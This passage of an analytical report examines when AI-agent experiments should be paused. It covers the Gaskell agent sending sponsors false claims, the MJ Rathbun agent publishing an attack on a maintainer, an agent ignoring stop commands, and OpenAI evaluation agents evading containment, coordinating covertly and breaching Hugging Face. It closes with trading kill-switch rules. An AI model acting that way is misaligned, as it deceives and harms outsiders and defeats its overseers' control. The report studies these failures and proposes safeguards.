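| Two baristas' jobs | Give notice and pay what the contracts require, or find the baristas other work |
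| Accounts with bakeries and wholesalers | Cancel pending orders and pay for goods already supplied |
| The lease | Reach an agreement with the landlord or keep paying rent |

None of this would have justified leaving the agent in control. Andon Labs could have removed its access to email and had a person run the café while the baristas kept serving. That would have kept the agent from giving officials another false name. It would also have paused the test of an autonomous business, but that would have been a loss to the experimenter rather than the customers.

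The shop was less prepared for such a handover in June, when the clerk could not sell a mug without Luna. Giving the clerk authority to take payments would let Andon Labs pause the agent and keep the shop open. The lease is a larger problem because it gives the company a financial reason to keep the shop open whatever the agent does. If the company had closed the shop at the end of September, it could have owed up to 30 more months' rent unless the landlord found another tenant. That rent comes to about $225,000, more than twice the agent's original budget.

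Both sites appear to have stayed open. SFGate found the shop trading in September, and Tuutti described the café as still running on November 12. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, phone and banking tools, and Andon Labs hopes Pion will lead to many more real-world experiments than the company could run itself. People who use Pion to run businesses may not have the money to honour an agent's promises, or colleagues to review its decisions.

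## Gaskell and MJ Rathbun: agents run by individuals

Andon Labs has staff to watch its agents and money to cover at least some of their mistakes. Someone who runs an agent at home may have neither, and usually has no ethics board to consult. In early 2026, individuals ran two experiments without the backing of an institution. Gaskell, an agent that three developers in Manchester set up to organise a meetup, misled potential sponsors. MJ Rathbun, which an anonymous operator had set to work on scientific software, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

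Both agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and choose its personality, tools and scheduled tasks. According to the volunteer, Shambaugh (2026), OpenClaw was released about two weeks before he posted *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on February 12, so neither experimenter could learn much from other people's experience.

### The Manchester meetup

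The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), billed the meetup as organised "entirely" by Gaskell, but Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes a larger operation of seven agents overseen by three humans. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, was behind the project.

Gaskell falsely told about two dozen possible sponsors that a Guardian reporter had agreed to cover the event. It also offered Semafor's reporter an "exclusive" that it had already offered to others. Anyone with access to its sent messages could have quickly seen that the offer wasn't exclusive. The agent also gave the reporter the names of other journalists it had contacted and some of their correspondence. Nazir told Semafor that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation.

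Another of the seven agents placed a £1,426 catering order without approval, and the project did not have the money to pay for it. The agent then lost its email access, which was a sensible restriction. A card spending cap might not have helped, because a caterer can accept an order by email and send the bill later.

The restriction covered only the agent that had placed the order. Gaskell could still write to reporters, and on the day of the event the website still named it as organiser and host. If the three humans knew about the false sponsor emails by then, they did not consider the emails a reason to take Gaskell off the job. The three would have had to pay any outstanding bill themselves, whereas the false claim mainly put other people's money at risk.

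The meetup took place on April 1 at a Motel One hotel, with five human speakers. Entry was free, so attendees risked only an evening and their travel costs. The website advertised drinks but no meal, so the loss of the catering did not break any promise made there. A caterer who had already bought ingredients for the order would have had stronger grounds for complaint.

The sponsors had more at stake. The website lists the hotel, Upstash (a software company that supported a raffle) and Equal Experts (a consultancy that also supplied a speaker). Publicity is much of what a sponsor pays for, so a company that signed up because it expected an article in a national newspaper would have been misled even if the evening went well.

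A pause would have helped most at the first sponsor email that mentioned the reporter. If a person had read that email before it went out, no sponsor would have received the claim. A pause right after it would have spared the other 20 or so recipients, provided the agent had not sent the emails in one batch. A pause after the last email would have been too late to spare anyone, and somebody would have had to send every recipient a correction. Stopping at the catering order would have protected the caterer but would not have corrected what the sponsors had already read.

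The project needed a rule to hold any message claiming that a named person or organisation has agreed to something, until somebody finds the agreement. That rule is narrow enough to write down beforehand, and it would have caught both this claim and the endorsement from Heifer International that AI Village's agents invented. The check takes one search of the inbox. It would have been little burden, since three people were available to do it and to run the event themselves if they had to pause the agents for a day.

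### MJ Rathbun's attack and the six days after it

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers had been receiving so many poor AI-written contributions that they began to require a human who could show they understood any new code. MJ Rathbun submitted a proposed speed improvement. Shambaugh had written up the task as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the fix would have. He closed the submission as a matter of routine.

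The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then commented under the rejected code, linking to the post and writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh later assembled a log of the agent's public activity on GitHub, following a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The account of the operator's role comes from a statement by someone who remains anonymous. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* gives the date of the submission, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) gives the date of the attack.

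| Date in February 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 | The agent submits its code and Shambaugh rejects it. A 59-hour stretch of unbroken activity begins that evening. | Public record |
| Wednesday 11 | Eight hours into the stretch, the agent publishes the attack. | Public record |
| Some time after | The agent tells the operator about negative feedback. The operator replies, "you should act more professional". | Operator's statement |
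| Thursday 12 | Shambaugh publishes his first account. | Public record |
| By the morning of Friday 13 | The agent has posted an apology, but the attack stays online. The stretch of activity ends. | Public record |
| The next few days | The agent goes on blogging and submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh appeals for its owner to come forward. | Public record |
| About Tuesday 17 | The operator comes forward anonymously. The account goes quiet at around this time. | Shambaugh's fourth post |

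Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as evidence. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), an interview from March 9, confirms that the agent was later shut down.

### The operator's explanation

Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They said they gave the agent very little guidance, never told it to attack anyone and did not read the post before it went up.

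The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh called it half-hearted. The "if" is hard to defend because Shambaugh had by then published three posts about what had happened to him. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

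Parts of the operator's statement make them look worse, which is a modest reason to believe those parts. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". These reports gave the operator a chance to approve the agent's replies, but the operator told it to stop asking. The operator had also told the agent to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. The blog was therefore both the operator's monitoring log and a public website, so anyone could read about a problem there as soon as the operator could.

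The technical precautions mostly protected the operator. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking but didn't protect the people the agent wrote about. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for any of them to notice a pattern of misuse.

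The operator published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it said not to be an asshole or leak private information, and that everything else was fair game. This was the closest thing to a stopping rule written in advance, but it didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would order one. The file also invited the agent to edit it, and the operator said they did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

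Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. He was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence on each side. The 59 hours of activity at all times of day make it very unlikely that a person was steering throughout, but somebody could still have typed one instruction on the first night. Shambaugh also quotes the agent saying that its operator's guidance came only after the attack. This is weak evidence that the agent acted without direction, because in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

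An account was publishing personal attacks on a stranger, so somebody needed to pause it and investigate, whether or not the operator had ordered the attacks. The operator's role does matter for choosing safeguards, because a stopping rule that relied on the operator would have been worthless if the operator had ordered the attacks.

### What the attack cost, and what should have triggered a pause

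A rule against false statements might not have been enough. The attack contained factual errors, and Shambaugh called it defamatory in February. But by March he had told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the untrue parts did him little damage and the damaging parts were partly true. The post was harmful because a machine had researched a private individual and published a case against him. A better trigger would be any public post that criticises a named person. Software could look for names and hold such posts for review, and a person would need about five minutes to read 1,100 words.

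The attack harmed Shambaugh, but the harm is hard to measure. By Shambaugh's own informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. He also spent hours writing a reply. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair containing quotations from him that an AI had invented, and had to retract it. The operator's agent did not write those quotations, but the article would not have existed without the attack.

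Shambaugh told Weiss that he was never frightened, because he could tell the author was an agent and there was probably no furious person behind it. Someone with less technical knowledge might have feared for their safety.

When the agent reported the negative feedback, the operator could have saved a copy of the post for anyone investigating, deleted the original, and paused the agent while reading the rest of the blog. Instead, the operator replied, "You should act more professional", without asking the agent to take the post down or saying which behaviour had been unprofessional. The apology may have been a response to this vague correction, but the attack was still online afterwards.

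Restarting the agent safely would have required more than adding a line to its personality file. When Weiss asked whether the operator could have told the agent not to be "such a jerk", Shambaugh replied that an agent with a different core personality is a different entity. That view is useful for setting restart conditions. A rewritten file starts a new run, so the agent's earlier record of harmless coding would be weak evidence of how it would behave. The operator could have tested the new version on invented rejections before letting it interact with real maintainers.

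### Supervision without a rule

Weak judgement may not fully explain the first case, nor neglect the second. Gaskell had three people nearby, and a costly order got a quick response. MJ Rathbun's operator seldom checked on the agent. But by the operator's account, the agent reported that people were angry, and the operator treated this as a question of manners. More frequent checks would have helped only if the operator had already decided that some kinds of conduct should interrupt or end the run.

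Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in watching the experiment to stop it. This is a guess about a stranger's motives, but it fits the six-day delay. Larger experimenters face the same conflict of interest. The Manchester team had a different reason to keep going, since they had a venue, speakers and a date.

### Cheap safeguards for one person

A lone experimenter can't appoint a monitoring committee, but several safeguards take almost no time or money. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from considering how they would have changed cases like these, which is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

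The option with the best support is to hold public posts and first messages to strangers until a person has read them. At Andon Labs, human review stopped an email to MIT and a sale of $5 laptops, and in both the Gaskell and MJ Rathbun cases the harmful text was short and easy to recognise. Review need not have spoiled MJ Rathbun's experiment, which was meant to test whether an agent could contribute code. The operator could have tested that with a private log instead of a public blog. However, an operator who tells an agent not to ask, as MJ Rathbun's did in messages to it, may approve everything unread.

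An individual running an agent can also name a second person who can stop the run. Evidence from the Manchester case is mixed. Three people were involved, which was apparently enough to deal with an unapproved order but not with a false claim. All three were also helping to put on the event. A friend with no part in the project would be less reluctant to interrupt it, much like the single independent monitor in the FDA's draft guidance. The friend would need ten minutes a day and a short list of reasons to stop the run.

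The second person also needs to be able to shut down the machine or revoke the agent's passwords, because the agent may not stop when told to. Willison reproduces messages from an OpenClaw user whose agent had started deleting email. Within about three minutes the user typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until the user ran to the computer. The second person should test the shutdown method once before the run begins.

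Publishing a contact address takes even less effort. Shambaugh had no way to reach MJ Rathbun's operator, so he had to ask everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. He told Weiss that tracing the operator would have taken subpoenas to GitHub and then to an email provider. Even an experimenter who fears harassment can provide an address, because it doesn't have to reveal their name. Messages should go to a person, since a complaint that only the agent reads may achieve nothing. Kim Bruning, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, also reported many attempts to hijack MJ Rathbun by planting instructions where it would read them.

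An address alone probably would not have ended MJ Rathbun's run sooner, because the operator already knew about some of the complaints. It might have helped more in Manchester, where a single email from a sponsor to a human might have exposed the false claim that The Guardian was coming.

With automatic expiry, the agent loses its access at a set time unless somebody renews the run. If the operator had started a 24-hour limit on the Tuesday evening and not renewed it, the agent would still have published the attack, but it would have stopped 16 hours later instead of running for six days. A four-hour limit, the length of AI Village's original working day, would have expired before the attack, although the agent might have written the attack in the next session with the rejection still in its notes.

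Expiry works well when an experimenter has forgotten about an agent, but does much less when the experimenter is paying some attention and doesn't mind what they see. MJ Rathbun's operator was exchanging short messages with the agent and could have renewed it with one more, and the Manchester team would surely have renewed theirs because it had an event to run. Renewal would be a better check if it required the experimenter to read the agent's latest public posts and write down what it had promised to whom.

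The limit also has to be outside the agent's control. MJ Rathbun managed its own scheduled tasks and could edit its own personality file, so it could have changed or ignored an expiry date written there. Passwords or access tokens that expire automatically would work, provided the agent cannot issue itself new ones. Someone would still have to deal with the consequences of the agent's earlier actions, because an expired agent can't take down an attack it has published or tell two dozen sponsors that no reporter is coming.

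All of these safeguards depend on the experimenter choosing to use them. Shambaugh favours rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. He accepts that no central company can impose limits on someone who runs open-source software with an open-source model. GitHub could still have suspended the account no matter who wrote the attack, but it would not have known about the operator's other accounts or been able to turn off the machine running the agent.

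## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: an alert that did not stop an evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was an internal evaluation, not a planned field experiment, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet. This report includes the case because the agents harmed outsiders and there is a record of people deciding whether to stop the evaluation. Unlike the individuals who ran Gaskell and MJ Rathbun, OpenAI had automatic monitoring and staff on call.

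The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an experimental model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards its customers get because it wanted to measure their full abilities. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and used accounts belonging to customers of other services.

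### Warnings in May and June

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and agents reaching the internet, without the company's permission for either. OpenAI does not name the team, say what the team did with the information, or mention a written rule that required the team to tell anyone.

OpenAI's agents may already have affected outsiders by then. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that a researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that the agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts in May. Nobody has found direct evidence linking this to the July attack.

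According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11 that could read messages left by earlier agents. The lack of a response in May then had more serious consequences, because the new model was learning in a setting where getting around the limits worked. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which became more common as training went on.

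On Saturday, June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, whose agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and does not identify who had the final say. The staff may have thought signs of hacking were normal in a hacking test, although the test asked agents to attack the software in their assigned tasks, not OpenAI's own network. They may also not have known about the May observation, which would have made this the second known breach of the same limits in about a month. OpenAI has not described any written threshold that applied to the decision.

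The tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and found the cause, but they had no agreed response, so more monitoring alone would not have solved the problem. A pause on June 27 would have come too late to stop the agents from gaining administrator rights over the internal service, which they had done on June 26. It could still have prevented what followed, since the agents began running their own commands on the service on June 29.

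### The July 5 shutdown and the restart

OpenAI intervened in early July because the agents' activity overloaded the internal service, which failed late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and closed the flaw they had found. The evaluations resumed on July 7.

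OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or describe a written condition for it. In practice, the condition seems to have been that the service was repaired. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had to explain why the agents had attacked the service or show that they would not do so again.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response restarted the evaluations without knowing that the agents had built a way to communicate, or how much it mattered. But one team had seen the agents' messages in May, and the on-call staff had identified them eight days before the shutdown.

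On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI does not say who made them. If staff were testing the repair, three attempts were a very small test. If agents made them, the agents were still trying to get out, which was a good reason to delay the restart.

Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8, at most about a day after the restart. Fixing the fault is too weak a standard for restarting agents that still have the same goal and can look for another way around the limits, although it is a normal standard for restarting a service after an outage.

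### How the intrusion ended

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI-assisted monitoring detected the intruder and staff then closed the flaws, removed the intruder's access and replaced the stolen credentials. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

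Hugging Face may not be the only reason the agents stopped when they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12, for reasons the outside investigators could not determine. Hugging Face also did not know whose agents they were, so it could defend its own systems but not ask anyone to shut the agents down.

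Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, after an alert, OpenAI's responders found a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems and began stopping the evaluation runs.

On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Other evidence also matched, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

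The delays below use the times in OpenAI's technical report, in UTC.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see agents on the internet, around May 26 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation, July 19 | About 54 days |
| First alert, June 27 | Responders take the internal service offline, July 5 | 8 days |
| First alert, June 27 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, July 11 | 14 days |
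| First alert, June 27 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation, July 19 | 22 days |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, July 11 at 16:07 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation, July 19 at 17:37 | 8 days and 1.5 hours |
| Final alert, July 19 at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation, July 19 at 17:37 | 5 hours and 34 minutes |

Even the shortest delay allowed serious harm. Less than three hours after the final alert, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The evaluation was also stopped too late to help Hugging Face, where the last known action had taken place six days earlier.

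### Hindsight and the missing count of alerts

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead. This is a stronger admission because it implies that staff made a mistake by the standards of the time, or that the standards were wrong.

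Judging the June 27 decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published. If the on-call staff saw 200 a month and nearly all were harmless, a rule to stop for each one would have interrupted research six or seven times a day. If they saw two a month, the decision to continue is much harder to defend.

The closest public figure comes from a different system, which monitors OpenAI's internal coding agents. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, but this figure does not measure how many of the alerts were harmless. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how many problems this kind of monitoring misses. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data to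 find out how often similar incidents occurred.

Before giving their advice, the staff investigated the alert and confirmed that agents were moving through the network, so the missing number matters less than it would if they had acted on the alert alone. The relevant comparison is with other confirmed cases of this kind, which are probably much rarer than alerts. If confirmed cases were common, that would be a reason to stop more evaluations.

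The staff deserve some allowance, since OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But they could have justified a pause without predicting an attack on another company. An evaluation can usually be run again, so a day's pause would have done OpenAI little harm compared with what followed.

### The new rule and the work OpenAI paused

OpenAI has since changed the default response to its most severe alerts. These now page safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27 the staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the alert had been classed among the most severe.

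The incident probably would have counted as a trigger. OpenAI is still writing its list of triggers, but its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. A person still has to pause the run, although the company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

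OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No such system was running on these evaluations. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation after learning what to look for.

For some other work, OpenAI already had a monitor that, according to the company, can pause a long session and let the user resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI had reason to switch off safeguards that would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. But a monitor that paused agents only when they left the test environment would not necessarily have lowered their scores on legitimate solutions.

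A limit on hopeless attempts might also have helped, much like stopping a clinical trial for futility. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the unauthorised communication. Stopping attempts on these tasks sooner would have reduced that risk, though OpenAI might have missed the first solution to a very hard task. OpenAI is now training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible.

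OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident, the company halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the experimental model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

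The incident was only part of the reason for these pauses. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at that level, and that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI therefore had a written threshold for a model's abilities, but it has not described having one at the time for agents' behavior during a test.

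### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. Nearly all the records they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, starting on July 29, 16 days after the last known action at Hugging Face. By then it was too late to recommend a pause, which a clinical trial's data monitoring committee can do while the trial is running.

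Their terms excluded the May events, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The June alert fell within the dates they covered, but they answered questions about what the agents did, not why staff let them continue. OpenAI is therefore still the main source on each of its stopping decisions.

The arrangement gave the investigators some independence. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says that the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced how they drafted and edited the report, but they stand by their findings.

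Public authorities may be able to ask questions that the investigators could not. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), when several state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has also issued a subpoena, which could reveal why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

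## Automated trading: loss limits and kill switches

OpenAI's on-call staff had time to investigate the June alert before they advised letting the evaluation continue. People who supervise automated trading may have only seconds, because a faulty program can make more than a thousand trades a second. US and EU regulators therefore require trading firms to set limits in advance that software enforces. The American firm Knight Capital had no such automatic halt on August 1, 2012, when about 45 minutes of unintended trading cost it more than $460 million.

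### A missed server at Knight Capital

Knight traded shares for customers and for itself, and its trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against Knight. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

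The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it from sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

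In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight's technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. The router generated about 4 million trades covering 397 million shares from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold short.

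The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and later merged with it.

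### Warnings and limits that stopped nothing

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

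Knight also had several controls that might have limited the damage, but each had a gap.

| Control | Gap |
|---|---|
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | Did not apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Position limits for some trading groups | Ignored orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | Nothing stopped when the account passed the limit |
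| Risk-monitoring screen | Gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in the first second. A firm of Knight's size might reasonably have wanted a much higher threshold for halting its router, but even a $100 million threshold would have halted it after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to position size, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

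A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The router needed to keep a running total of the shares it was ordering and compare it with the number customers had asked for. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Technology staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

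The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff did not need to understand the fault to see that the positions were growing. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have cost Knight money, since the router handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, but much less than leaving it connected did.

Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

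### The US market access rule

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent such an accident under the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which had applied since July 2011. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in the agency's first case under the rule.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit threshold, or the broker itself past a preset capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. These financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit while it is losing money.

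The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the threshold amounts to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". The broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how the threshold limits its exposure.

Suppose a broker gives a customer a $5 million limit, and the customer has already sent orders worth $4.8 million. A new order for $300,000 may be ordinary, but it would bring the total to $5.1 million, so the broker's software must reject it before it reaches the exchange. SEC staff do not accept a system that sends the order and then tries to cancel it, because somebody may trade against it before the cancellation goes through.

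The limit counts orders when the broker sends them, before anyone knows whether they will lose money. This is much like counting an agent's outstanding commitments. A threshold on losses alone triggers later. Knight, for example, could not know its full loss until it had got rid of the shares.

A broker may raise a threshold after the threshold has blocked an order, provided the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. This allows a customer with a legitimate reason to trade more than usual. The written reasons are important because a broker could also raise a threshold to keep a profitable customer trading.

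The rule requires a review at least once a year and an annual certification by the chief executive. These requirements achieved little at Knight, which mostly used its reviews to list existing controls and confirm that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, wording the SEC treated as an unintentional drafting error.

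Firms still have trouble setting their own limits. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* summarises findings by FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. Some firms had set unreasonable thresholds and failed to document why they considered them reasonable.

### Kill switches and automatic halts in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains the main EU rules for firms that use trading algorithms. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges and other venues it uses. For this to work, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.

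Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or stop a program from sending new orders. At Knight, a kill switch that only cancelled orders would have left the firm with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and a router still running. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind.

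Trading venues need their own kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue can cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. This lets someone outside the firm act when the firm's own controls fail.

The EU also requires a trading system to switch off automatically after a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The rule specifies who can restart the system but not what they must check first. A hurried employee could restart a faulty program without finding the cause, much as OpenAI restarted its evaluations after repairing only the service the agents had attacked.

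A firm may override its limits to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. Its risk management staff must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise these controls. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader who can then proceed, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override alone. Traders also may not split a blocked order into smaller ones to get around a hard block. ESMA expects firms to check the combined size of child orders against the original order, a check Knight lacked, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot keep trading.

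At least two groups must watch the trading as it happens: the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that does not report to the trader. The ESMA briefing reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rules out both the head of the trading desk and the IT department as independent monitors. The IT department may understand the system but lacks the authority to challenge a trader. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and firms must test whether they can reach the right people outside trading hours.

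Before using an algorithm, a firm must limit the number and value of the algorithm's orders, the size of its positions, and the number of securities and venues it can trade. Each year the firm reviews its controls and tests them with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the lag in Knight's monitoring screen. ESMA also expects firms to count how often their limits are triggered, which helps them find thresholds that are too loose or that interrupt trading needlessly.

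It is hard to tell how many accidents these rules prevent, because orders that software blocks don't make the news. The rules have not prevented every accident. After a flash crash (a sudden fall in share prices) hit Nordic markets in 2022, European regulators examined firms' controls. They found that most firms had limits in place but set and managed them in different ways, and not always robustly.

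### How the controls work together

A well-designed system checks each order's price and size to catch large individual errors, then adds the order to a running total to catch small errors that accumulate. If the total would pass the limit, the software automatically rejects the order and stops the program. The program stays off until a designated person has investigated and authorised it to resume.

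An automatic halt can leave a firm holding shares it was about to sell, and a limit that is too tight will interrupt normal business. Firms can reduce these problems by setting a lower threshold that only triggers a warning, and by deciding beforehand who will take over the open positions.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

An order to buy shares contains a quantity and usually a price, so software can calculate its value and compare that with a limit. An email falsely naming a food bank as a partner has no such value to calculate, so a person or another program must recognise the claim, find out that it is false and decide how serious it is. A language model can help, but it will miss some false claims and flag some true ones.

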